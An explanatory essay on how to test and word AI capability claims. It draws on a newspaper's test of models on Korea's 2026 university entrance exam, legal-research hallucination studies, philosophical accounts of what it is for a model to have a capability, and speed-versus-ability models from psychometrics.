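# Testing and wording AI capability claims: telling speed on a narrow test from competence that transfers

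## What a capability claim says, and how a fast high score can mislead

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task, such as solving school mathematics or writing working software. Developers make these claims when they release a model, newspapers repeat them, and buyers, regulators and safety researchers act on them. The evidence is usually a score on a limited set of tasks, while the claim covers a whole field of work. Judging the claim mostly means working out how much of it the score supports.

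A newspaper test from South Korea shows how hard it can be to interpret even a perfect score. The College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) is the country's university entrance exam, most recently held on 19 November 2026. A reporter gave the English and mathematics papers to Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model from Anthropic, and simply asked it to solve the questions and return the answers. All 74 answers matched the official keys, according to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*. The model later estimated that it had taken less than five minutes.

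Of the 74 questions, 28 were in English reading and 46 in mathematics. The reporter left out the English listening part, and the test did not cover Korean, history or the sciences. In mathematics, a student has 100 minutes to answer 30 questions, 22 common ones and eight from one of three electives (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*). Opus 5.5 answered the common questions and all three electives. It ran at the "High" effort setting, which controls how much computation a model may use before it answers. By its own account, it converted the PDF pages into images because the formulas had come through as garbled text, and it ran Python code on two statistics questions to enumerate every possible combination.

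The reporter also tried two free products. Perplexity got 71 of the 74 questions right. ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. The Korea Times warned that this was not a controlled ranking of the models, since the timings were approximate, the settings differed and nobody had standardised tool use. It still concluded that AI could handle demanding exam questions far faster than any human test-taker, with the accuracy of top students. That is a fair conclusion for these questions, but shortening it to "AI is now as good at mathematics as the best students" claims more than the test showed.

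### Four questions inside one headline

Every answer was right. A system's *performance* is what it did on the particular occasions when someone tested it, and its *score* is the number that sums up that performance, here 74 out of 74. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. The CSAT papers and their answer keys served as a benchmark here, though they were written for students. The broadcaster SBS reported a similar result. In *10분 만에 푼 국영수 '만점'…"지금의 수능, 더는 안돼*, 정 reported that the latest ChatGPT model got full marks on the same exam's Korean, mathematics and English papers, while Google's Gemini Neon missed two English questions.

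The model was probably quick, but the five minutes are its own estimate, and they don't separate latency from throughput. *Latency* is the time a system takes to finish one task. *Throughput* is the number of tasks it finishes in a given time, including by running copies in parallel. Five minutes for 74 questions is about four seconds each, which is a throughput figure, and the hardest geometry problem may have taken much longer. Neither measures the quality of the answers. When a Japanese start-up ran three models on Japan's university entrance test in January 2026, the slowest was also the most accurate. GPT 5.2 Thinking scored 97% and took two or three times as long as its two rivals, which scored 91% each, according to 세계일보's *日 대입시험서 챗GPT 9과목 ‘만점’…제미나이 꺾었다*.

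Whether the system would be right on other questions depends on which questions. The *domain of a claim* is the set of tasks and conditions the claim is supposed to apply to. The Korean result directly covers 74 questions. A claim about next November's exam has a slightly wider domain, and a claim about university mathematics has a far wider one. *Transfer* is success on tasks that differ in a stated way from those a system was trained or tested on. Next November's exam would mainly test transfer to new questions in a familiar format.

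The main threat to any such extension is *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Here the newspaper's test looks better than most. The exam's writers have no outside contact for about 40 days beforehand. In *‘국어 지문도 안 봤는데 다 맞혔다’*, 장 (2026), a reporter for the Herald Business newspaper, was already using Opus 5.5 two days before the exam, when the questions were not yet public. Unless Anthropic changed the model in between, its training data almost certainly contains no exact copies of them.

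The model may have seen close copies of the exam questions. Of the 30 mathematics questions a student faced, 15 were linked to study material from the educational broadcaster EBS, according to 세계일보's *국어 ‘불수능’ 피했다… 작년과 비슷한 수학서 변별력 확보*. Students had that material too. The Korea Times article also does not say whether the model could search the web, which matters once answer keys are online.

Two months earlier, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a perfect 450 on the previous CSAT, which was labeled "2026" but held in November 2025. The questions and answers had been public for ten months, and The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026) noted that nobody could rule out prior exposure. Pyeon and colleagues had transcribed the same year's mathematics paper and begun testing within two hours of its release, using only models that had come out before the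 exam. A perfect score under those conditions supports a wider claim than a perfect score on the same questions ten months later.

Does the score show the ability that the exam is meant to measure in students? A *capability* is what a system would reliably do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. That makes it a claim about occasions nobody has tested yet, which a record of past performance can support but never simply equals. (How far a score is evidence for the ability the test is named after is its construct validity.)

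The "stated conditions" include the *harness*, the software that gives a model prompts, tools and memory during a test, which can affect the score. Opus 5.5's harness let it turn PDF pages into images and run Python. In 세계일보's *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득*, another reporter took the same exam wearing camera glasses that sent photographs of the page to ChatGPT. The mathematics paper took 15 minutes and scored 90 out of 100. The Korean paper took 45 minutes and scored 84, because its long passages did not fit in the camera's view and some of the text was cut off or blurred. A ChatGPT model tested by SBS got full marks on both papers. The two tests may have used different versions of ChatGPT, so the glasses may not explain the whole gap, but the 84 is not a reliable measure of how well ChatGPT understands Korean.

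### Why an exam can be more informative about a student than about a model

The CSAT is meant to test whether students have the academic abilities they need at university. Its 30 mathematics questions do this fairly well, even though no university course consists of answering 30 short questions. The exam works because admissions officers can rely on a great deal of background knowledge about people, some of which does not apply to AI models.

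Someone who can multiply two-digit numbers on paper can, with more patience, multiply five-digit numbers, because the method is the same, so we assume the two skills go together. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes tests in which GPT-4 and its predecessors multiplied one- and two-digit numbers perfectly but got hardly any four- and five-digit problems right. Those models are old, so the result doesn't show how well current ones do arithmetic. It does show that an inference that is safe for a schoolchild was badly wrong for models with the same score on the easy questions.

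Another such assumption concerns memory. A student can drill past papers for years and still retain only a small part of what a model's training data may contain. So recall is an unlikely explanation when a student solves an unfamiliar-looking problem, but it is a plausible one for a model until somebody rules it out. It also matters who prepares for the test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers who know the tasks in a human intelligence test can work out the solution themselves and write it into a program.

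A high score can also mislead when readers assume that the model reached its answers in the intended way. 장 photographed a single page of the previous year's Korean exam, with four questions about two poems and a prose piece. The texts were on the preceding page, which the model was not given. Opus 5.5, without web search, got all four right. Random guessing among five options would do that about once in 600 tries. The model's explanations describe using clues on the page. A phrase in one question's options revealed the mood of a poem in another, and an explanatory box supplied the standard for judging the prose. The model marked three of its four answers as low-confidence and described one as practically a guess. 장 notes that the exam was a year old and may have been in the training data.

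Either explanation makes it harder to treat the score as evidence of reading. A right answer about a poem normally suggests that the student has read the poem. A student might also do well from the options alone, but nobody tested this by giving the same page to a class. Four questions are also very few, but there is older evidence of the same kind. Ananya reports that on a test of common sense where guessing would give 50%, the language model RoBERTa had scored above 80% in some cases and still got at least 60% right after researchers turned the sentences into nonsense.

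Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the general point in the terms of measurement theory. They compare testing a language model with a human exam to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may show a number, and if the number is zero nobody concludes that the robot is dead. Their formal version starts from a standard model of how a test question works:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

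Here $X_i$ is the mark on question $i$, $\xi$ is the ability behind it, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for the question, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the mark responds to the ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Test designers estimate these values from the answers of a particular population. To carry the test over to a new group $g$, they need *measurement invariance*:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

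Two test-takers with the same ability should have the same spread of results, whichever group they belong to. If a model can pick the right option without having read the poem, then the link between mark and reading ability on that question, $\lambda_i$, is probably weaker for the model than for a typical student, and the same mark would then be weaker evidence of reading ability.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that people should stop evaluating AI with human tests altogether, which goes further than their argument requires. Their worked example is a personality questionnaire, and the trait it is meant to measure may not exist in a model. Their objection is weaker for mathematics. Thirteen of the 46 questions in the exam paper that Pyeon and colleagues used ask for a whole number between 0 and 999, with no answer options that could give clues. If the claim is only that Opus 5.5 answers CSAT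 mathematics questions correctly, the score is direct evidence, because the claim doesn't involve a hidden human trait. The objection applies when the claim extends from the questions to the ability they stand for in people.

### Crediting too much and crediting too little

One way to misread a score is to credit a system with more than it can do. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, gives an example in her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025). Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, scored 87% on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, under the label "graduate-level reasoning". Readers may draw very different conclusions from this score. One may take it as evidence of reasoning in general, another as a sign that the model can write a research paper, and a third as a sign that it can help with school homework.

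The opposite error is to underestimate a system, often because something other than the ability in question lowered its score. In 2023 GPT-4 answered only about half of the CSAT's Korean questions correctly. In an interview for 오마이뉴스's *3년 전 수능, AI로 의대 합격?* (2026), Kim Si-ho, a Yonsei University professor who has tested models on the exam for years, attributes the wrong answers to tables and boxed text that the model could not interpret. Similarly, free ChatGPT got 32 out of 46 in The Korea Times' test, but only two of its answers were wrong. It marked the other 12 as unconfirmed, which is a different failing from being unable to do the mathematics.

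A buyer who overestimates a system pays for one that fails on the firm's own documents, perhaps after staff have stopped checking its work. Underestimating a system means rejecting one that would have worked with cleaner scans.

The stakes are higher for a regulator. Reuel points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model carries systemic risk, a category that brings its developer heavier obligations. An inflated score can put those obligations on a harmless model, while a depressed score can let a dangerous model escape them. The Korean authorities face a smaller version of the problem. Some people want to jam phone signals in exam halls to stop AI-assisted cheating, so 장 also tried a small Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, on a phone in flight mode. It answered in 2.8 seconds and got one of the four questions right, roughly what guessing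 would give. That result could falsely reassure an official, because the phone had the same photograph, with the poems missing, and the test shows very little about how an offline model would do with the whole paper in view.

When a safety evaluator tests whether a system could do serious harm, underestimating its ability is usually worse than overestimating it, because the developer may then release the system without the safeguards it needs. But overestimating it ties up safeguards and scarce staff on a threat that doesn't exist, and people who have heard several false alarms pay less attention to the next warning. For a protective ability, such as spotting another system's misbehaviour, overestimating is usually the worse mistake because it leaves people exposed.

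Trying not to underestimate a system tends to make evaluators overestimate it. More time, better tools and repeated attempts make them less likely to miss an ability, but also produce scores that ordinary users will never get from the system. Evaluators can avoid both errors by recording what each test allowed, which is easiest in a certain order. They first write down which system the claim is about, which tasks and conditions it covers, and what would count as success. They then check speed and the number of attempts, since either can make a score look more impressive than it is. Next, they test the system on unfamiliar tasks, such as those in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and on altered versions of questions it already answers well. If the skill holds up, they check whether the score predicts results outside the test and how the system compares with people working under equal conditions. They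 word the claim last, and for the Korean exam it would be much longer than the headline.

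## Stating what is claimed: the system, the tasks, the conditions and the standard of success

The claim "The model can do legal research" is almost impossible to prove wrong. If one of the model's memos cites an invented case, whoever made the claim can reply that the request was unusual, that the user wrote a poor prompt, that the new version does better, or that a lawyer would have caught the mistake. Any of these replies might be true, and the claim rules none of them out.

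### Five fields to fill in

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a way to write claims that can be shown to be false. He describes each test, and each use that someone hopes to justify with it, under the same five headings. The *object* is the exact system tested. The *population* is the rule for deciding which cases count. The *conditions* are the settings in which people run the system, the *outcome* is what they record, and the *period* is the versions and dates the claim covers.

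In his fictional running example, a developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a base model before anyone has built a product around it. An Ontario employment-law group is considering a product that uses this model. The product takes a lawyer's request, searches the firm's legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer then checks line by line.

| Field | The developer's benchmark | The firm's proposed use |
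|---|---|---|
| Object | One named build of the base model | The model build, database index, search settings, prompts, drafting template, citation checker and review procedure together |
| Population | Unseen questions written to the benchmark's templates, with the legal materials supplied | Logged requests in English, under Ontario law, asking whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice is reasonable |
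| Conditions | The developer's prompt, settings, tools and marking method | The firm's own database and written review instructions |
| Outcome | Whether the answer matches a reference answer | Whether a substantive defect remains in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the evaluation | The next six months |

People would describe both columns as "the model" doing "legal tasks", but the two columns differ in every row. The firm's decision depends on how well the model would do in the setup described in the right-hand column, and the high score was measured in the left-hand one.

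The population row needs particular care because it has to let readers sort requests into those the claim covers and those it doesn't. "Legal tasks" is too broad for that, since it only names a topic. Reynolds's rule works because it excludes other jurisdictions, other subjects, novel constitutional issues and requests with too few facts to research. The object row is also easy to get wrong. A model connected to a database is a different object from the model alone, so the description should include the harness.

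With the fields filled in, the firm can make the testable claim that fewer than 3% of its reviewed memos on termination clauses will contain a substantive defect, as long as the request meets the rule and nobody changes the configuration or the review procedure. A memo has a substantive defect if a citation can't be traced to a source, a cited passage doesn't support the point, or the memo omits a controlling authority (a source of law that governs the question). Two lawyers list those authorities before they see any memo, so the system's search results can't shape the standard.

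The firm also decides in advance what would refute the claim. It sets aside 200 later files for each type of request. The results support the claim if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no final memo contains a dead citation. They refute it if the lower bound is above 3% or any final memo contains a dead citation. Any other result leaves the claim unresolved.

Reynolds's invented results include all three verdicts. On termination clauses, one defective memo in 200 gives an upper bound of 2.35% on the defect rate, which is below the 3% limit and supports the claim. When the testers add similar-looking but irrelevant cases to the search results, two defective memos give an upper bound of 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved for that condition. On reasonable notice, 18 defective memos give a lower bound of 5.90%, so the claim fails. One more defective memo is enough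 to change the verdict from "supported" to "unresolved", which gives some idea of how much testing a precise claim needs. No benchmark could supply the 3% limit, which comes from the firm's view of the stakes.

### One score, several descriptions

Filling in the fields does not show how far a result extends beyond the cases tested. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman calls an emerald "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after that date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

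A benchmark score can fit several descriptions of what a model can do. Suppose a model does well on a thousand legal questions that come with the relevant text. This could be described as "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about supplied text", or "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions fit every answer, but they lead to different expectations when a lawyer sends a request with no text attached and the model has to find the current law itself. Another thousand questions from the same templates wouldn't show which description is right, because all three would fit those answers too.

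Nobody expects blue emeralds, but "answering questions about supplied text" is an ordinary description and probably a safer one than "legal reasoning". Goodman's solution, which he called entrenchment, was to prefer terms that people have long used to make successful predictions. That favours "green" over "grue", but for AI it could favour the wrong description, because the long record of successful predictions using "legal reasoning" is only about people. Rather than rely on entrenchment alone, Reynolds asks evaluators to state which description they are extending and then test it where rival descriptions lead to different predictions, in this case by taking away the supplied text.

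### When two sound studies don't add up

Suppose the firm has two good studies. In one, the model answers 90% of unseen supplied-text questions correctly. In the other, lawyers who review the product's drafts catch 99% of the fabricated citations. It is tempting to conclude that the reviewed memos will nearly always be sound. Reynolds states a principle that blocks this conclusion:

$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

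$Warr(C)$ means that the evidence for step $C$ is good enough for its intended use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the inference that takes step $C_1$ and then step $C_2$. Having good enough evidence for each step does not guarantee good enough evidence for the combined inference.

In the legal example, neither percentage covers the search stage. Suppose the product fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests. The benchmark would miss this because it supplied the text, and the review study would miss it because it counted only fabricated citations. Both percentages could be accurate while a fifth of the final memos are defective. Multiplying 90% by 99% gives 89%, but that figure doesn't measure anything. To close the gap, the firm would also have to count missing authorities, and have its reviewers check each memo against an independent list or run their own search.

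A chain can also fail when the two studies fit together perfectly. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the state of its draft and $Z$ the state of the memo after review. To predict the final memo from the score, one needs

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d,\, B)\; P(D=d \mid B)$$

A study that compares benchmark scores with draft defects gives the last term, $P(D \mid B)$. A study of reviewers usually gives $P(Z \mid D)$, their success rate averaged over all systems, but the formula uses $P(Z \mid D, B)$, their success rate with systems that have this particular score. The average is a safe substitute if the score adds no information about the review once the state of the draft is known. This condition fails if high-scoring systems make mistakes that are harder to spot.

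A reviewer catch rate pooled across systems can be badly wrong for one of them. In a hypothetical example, two systems each draft the same 500 memos. The low scorer produces 180 defective memos, mostly with fake citations, and reviewers catch 175. The high scorer produces only 20, mostly with missing cases, and reviewers catch 5. Overall, reviewers catch 180 of the 200 defective memos, or 90%. Applying that rate to the high scorer predicts that 2 defective memos will remain after review, but 15 do, compared with 5 for the low scorer.

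The firm can avoid the chain by testing its own reviewed memos, as in the 200-file study. Reynolds calls this replacement. It may be all the firm needs, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is valid. The firm tested a single product, whose benchmark score is the same for every request, so the score can't explain why some memos had defects and others didn't.

### The "hallucination-free" legal tools

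Legal publishers have sold products on an argument with a similar gap. In 2023 and 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate American legal research, launched AI tools that search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model along with the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies inferred from how the tools work that their answers would be accurate, and neither published evidence for that step.

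In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three AI tools between March and May 2024 on 202 legal questions they had publicly registered beforehand. They marked the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the point. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated on 43% of questions, according to a chart in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Searching a database probably helped, but the hallucination rates were still well above zero.

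Much of the dispute is over what counts as success. LexisNexis's claim that its tool was "hallucination-free" was true in the narrowest sense, since the tool linked to real documents. But when Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by a different judge. They point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be "hallucination-free" by that standard.

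The hallucination rates also depend on whether one counts incomplete answers, such as refusals and claims without a citation. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, against 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among the remaining answers, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in nearly half and Lexis+ AI in about a fifth. A buyer who saw only the overall rates would have thought the two tools were about equally reliable.

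The questions included 22 with a false premise and 70 on points that vary by court or had changed over time, so 17% is not the error rate in ordinary legal work. The products have also changed since the study, and *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), another LLRX article, advises reading it with caution for that reason. The advertised claim "hallucination-free" allowed no exceptions, however, so a substantial error rate on any fair set of legal questions was still enough to refute it.

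### What it takes to have a capability

The firm's claim about its memos is a prediction about one workflow, whereas "the model can do legal research" seems to attribute something more lasting to the model itself. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to work out what that is. They begin with the view they think most machine-learning practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some conditions.

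That view gives the wrong answer when success is a coincidence. In their example, Kevin seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have seen all of these vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Likewise, a model instructed to output 57 whatever anyone asks will always answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers.

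Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Roughly,

$$M \text{ can do } \varphi \iff \text{there are conditions } B \text{ in which, reliably, if } M \text{ tries to do } \varphi,\ M \text{ succeeds}$$

"Tries" is shorthand here and doesn't assume that a model has intentions. A model tries to add if addition is the best explanation of its output. The proposed test has two parts. If someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, the output should change. If someone changes only the wording, the output should stay the same. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part. A model that adds but gets the sum wrong can still pass both parts. If it couldn't, every attempt would count as a success. Evaluators then exclude the outputs that weren't attempts and measure how often the rest are right.

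Machine-learning papers don't all use the word this way. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of answering it correctly on a single try exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. This definition is useful for studying what training changes in a model, but few lawyers would say that an assistant "can" find the controlling case if it does so once in a hundred tries. Harding and Sharadin would want more reliability than that for most tasks, though they allow that a single success may be enough to worry about for something like producing hate speech.

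Their account separates general ability from ability in given circumstances. Suppose a model that could write malware runs behind a perfect filter that blocks all malware. The model keeps its general ability, but the filtered product can't write malware. A system can also perform well in given circumstances without having the general ability. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who only handled vases Kevin had memorised, he would do the job perfectly well but still be unable to spot a forgery he had never seen. A firm buying a product mostly needs to know what the product can do in its own circumstances, while somebody worried about thieves copying the model and running it without the filter needs to know about the general ability.

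Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a problem with the account. Suppose training made a model refuse a harmful task so completely that no prompt could get it to try. "It would succeed if it tried" might still be true, yet most people would say that training had removed the ability. They mention a possible fix, which is to require that some action available to the model would lead to success. In practice, refusal training isn't that thorough, since clever prompts or a little further training can often undo it.

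### Why "cannot" needs its own evidence

A claim that a model can't do something is the negation of this definition, and the negation is much harder to establish:

$$M \text{ cannot do } \varphi \iff \text{there are no conditions } B \text{ in which, reliably, if } M \text{ tries to do } \varphi,\ M \text{ succeeds}$$

To show that a model can do a task, an evaluator needs only one set of conditions under which it succeeds. Showing that it can't requires ruling out every set of conditions, and a failed test rules out at most one. The model may have failed because the prompt was confusing, because it lacked a tool it needed, or because it refused, in which case it didn't attempt the task. The 12 mathematics answers that free ChatGPT left unconfirmed on the Korean exam were probably not attempts either.

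Sometimes a model fails at an earlier step than the one the test is about. A model that gets a question about a chart wrong may have misread the chart or may have botched the arithmetic. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, separates the two by measuring the same task in three ways:

$$NC = P(\text{success} \mid \text{no help}), \quad IC = P(\text{success} \mid \text{correct earlier steps supplied}), \quad RC = P(\text{success} \mid \text{false earlier steps supplied})$$

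If the model does badly alone ($NC$) but well when given the correct chart readings ($IC$), it can do the arithmetic, and its problem is reading the chart. If it still does badly with the correct readings, the claim that it can't do the arithmetic is stronger. $RC$ shows how much incorrect readings mislead it.

Bad luck is another possibility. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) works out what follows if a model fails the same problem 128 times in a row. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is approximately

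$$\frac{3}{128} \approx 0.023$$

A model that solves the problem 2.3% of the time would still fail all 128 attempts in about one experiment out of twenty. That success rate is far too low for a lawyer who needs the right answer today, but high enough for someone who can make thousands of attempts and check the results automatically. The 2.3% bound also assumes independent attempts under the same conditions, so failures with a bad prompt, however many, don't limit how often the model might succeed with a good one.

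To be believable, a claim that a model cannot do a task needs a record of serious efforts to get the model to succeed. Evaluators should try several prompts, supply the tools a competent user would have, count refusals separately and report the number of attempts. They can also give the model a small amount of extra training on the task. Harding and Sharadin point out that, strictly speaking, this creates a new model. But if very little training produces success, the original probably had the ability already.

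It is often better to make a narrower claim that a test can support, such as "With web search and these five prompts, the model solved none of the 40 problems in 128 attempts each." Readers can then decide whether a better prompt or another tool would probably change the result.

### Two ways of marking out a domain

Engineers who build self-driving cars faced this problem early, because no car can drive everywhere. Under J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, they declare an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, which can include road type, area, weather, time of day and traffic. A company might declare city streets inside a mapped district, below 40 miles an hour and without snow. A car at Level 4 of the standard drives itself within a limited domain like this one, while a Level 5 car can drive itself wherever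 and whenever a human driver reasonably could.

An operational design domain covers population and conditions well but leaves out the system's driving performance. Two Level 4 cars with identical domains could have very different crash rates. The method also depends on someone noticing when the car is leaving its domain. Sensors can often detect heavy snow, but a legal research tool has no sensor that detects a novel constitutional issue. In Reynolds's example, a person would probably have to read each request and decide whether it meets the rule.

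Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (at least the 90th), "virtuoso" (at least the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow or general. The grid makes it easy to say that a chess program is superhuman at chess and useless at other tasks.

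The grid rates how good a system is, which an operational design domain doesn't, but it specifies much less about the circumstances. A cell in the grid doesn't record the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts or the cost. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks without a fixed list, so two evaluators could choose different tasks and put the same system in different rows. Adding more subjects to the test doesn't fully solve this, just as observing more green emeralds doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle. Reynolds argues that passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits the hypothesis of general ability, but fits equally well the hypothesis that the system does well on short, self-contained problems in a familiar format.

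The argument over whether AGI has arrived shows what happens when a claim doesn't specify the system, the tasks, the conditions and the standard of success. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to a *Nature* essay claiming that AI already has human-level intelligence. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and that others have since redefined it as doing a large share of economically useful work or scoring well on benchmarks. They are right that changing the definition can turn a "no" into a "yes" without any new evidence. But their own definition requires flexibility, generality and reliability without saying how much of each would be enough, so a sceptic could keep saying "not yet" whatever the systems did.

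### No list of conditions is ever complete

One could object that filling in the fields only postpones the problem, because a claim always depends on more conditions than anyone can write down. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the *qualification problem*. In *Circumscription* (1980) he used the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and one can keep adding such requirements indefinitely. The law firm's claim also depends on unstated conditions, such as the database being online, the reviewers being awake and the legislature not having rewritten the statute overnight.

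McCarthy wanted machines to reason as people do, by assuming that a boat will work unless they know of something that prevents it. This assumption is sensible for someone who has to cross a river, but it is more dangerous in a capability claim because it lets the claimant excuse every failure. If the tool gets a memo wrong, the claimant can always blame some unusual feature of the request, which makes the claim as hard to refute as "the model can do legal research".

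In practice, testers can name the conditions most likely to matter and test those. Reynolds calls them plausible defeaters, meaning actual differences between the test and the use that could change the result. For the law firm, they include irrelevant cases in the search results, a new database index, different review instructions and a later version of the model. He would choose them using past failures, knowledge of the field, evidence about how the system works and the concerns of the people it affects. Magesh and colleagues measured other products, but they found that retrieval tools can cite real cases for claims those cases do not support, so the firm should check for this too.

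Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a procedure from psychological testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from a score, list the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against each condition, narrow the conclusion to fit, and then repeat the process. Even the modest conclusion that a model will do equally well on new questions of the same kind normally needs three conditions. The test questions must be independent of the model, which they are not if they leaked into its training data (contamination). They must also be a random sample of that kind of question, and there must be enough of them.

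Reynolds admits that the list will still miss things and that a claimant could make a failing claim pass by narrowing it. The best protection is to write the list before the test. If the tool then fails for an unlisted reason, the failure should count against the claim, and the new condition can go into the next version, which needs fresh evidence. The length of the list can depend on the stakes. A firm that uses the tool only to suggest search terms could need only a short list, while a firm that sends its memos to court without further checks would need a much longer one.

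## Separating speed from ability

A capability claim should state the time taken, along with other test conditions, but headlines often confuse speed with ability. Opus 5.5's perfect score on the Korean exam sounded more impressive because the model finished in five minutes, but its answers would have been just as good if it had taken two hours.

Psychologists who write tests for people have long distinguished speed tests from power tests. A *speed test* has easy items and too little time to finish them. For example, an employer might give job applicants three minutes to compare as many pairs of account numbers as they can. With enough time, nearly all the applicants would get every pair right, so the score mainly measures how fast they work. A *power test* has hard items and ample time, so the score mainly measures how difficult a problem someone can solve. Most school exams mix the two.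 A student with 100 minutes for 30 mathematics questions can lose marks by not knowing the method or by running out of time, and the total doesn't show which.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the difficulty at which they would have an even chance of success with infinite time. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* applies his definition to modern power tests. These tests don't need unlimited time, because once people work slowly enough, slowing down further usually improves their results very little. A score that ignores time reflects only a person's "effective ability", the level they reached at the speed at which they happened to work.

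Assuming infinite time is harmless when testing people, because they run out of ideas, but it causes problems when testing computers. With infinite time, a simple program that tried every possible proof in turn would prove every theorem that has a proof, and Thurstone's definition would rank it above every human mathematician. A power test for a machine therefore needs a generous but finite time limit, which the tester has to state.

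People with higher intelligence scores tend to react faster on very simple tasks, according to *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test*, although researchers still argue about how much this explains. Many of the studies also measured reasoning with time-limited tests, so the time limit may account for some of the link. Quick answers aren't always a sign of ability. More able children can take longer to answer when they get something wrong, as the title of *Faster ≠ Smarter: Children with Higher Levels of Ability Take Longer to Give Incorrect Answers* indicates.

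### What a stopwatch measures

Psychologists have a standard way of modelling how long someone takes over a question. Jo and Wilson, two MIT researchers, adapt it to AI in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026). The human version, which Wim van der Linden published in 2007, is

$$\log T_{ij} = \tau_i - \phi_i\,\zeta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the time person $j$ takes on question $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the question's time intensity, or how long it typically takes. The person's speed is $\zeta_j$, and $\phi_i$ is how strongly the time on this question depends on speed. The speed term has a minus sign because faster people take less time, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Halving a time lowers its logarithm by about 0.69, whether the question took ten seconds or ten minutes.

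This equation does not account for whether the answer is right, so psychologists usually pair it with a separate model of correct answers and estimate from the data how strongly speed and ability are correlated.

For people, response times also give clues about how they reached an answer. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* mentions guessing as a process that can invalidate a measurement, and an answer that arrives before anyone could have read the question is probably a guess. Jo and Wilson warn against reading an AI system's times this way, because hardware, network delays and the grouping of requests often determine them. Their version is

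$$\log T_{ij} = \tau_i + \phi_i\,\zeta_j + \beta^\top Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The new term collects these outside influences. $Z_{ij}$ lists the conditions of the run, such as the hardware and how busy the server was, and $\beta$ is how much each one lengthens or shortens the time. $\zeta_j$, which stood for a person's speed in the first equation, is now the model's "deliberation propensity", or how much computation it tends to spend. Its sign is positive because more computation takes longer, so a high $\zeta_j$ now means a slower model.

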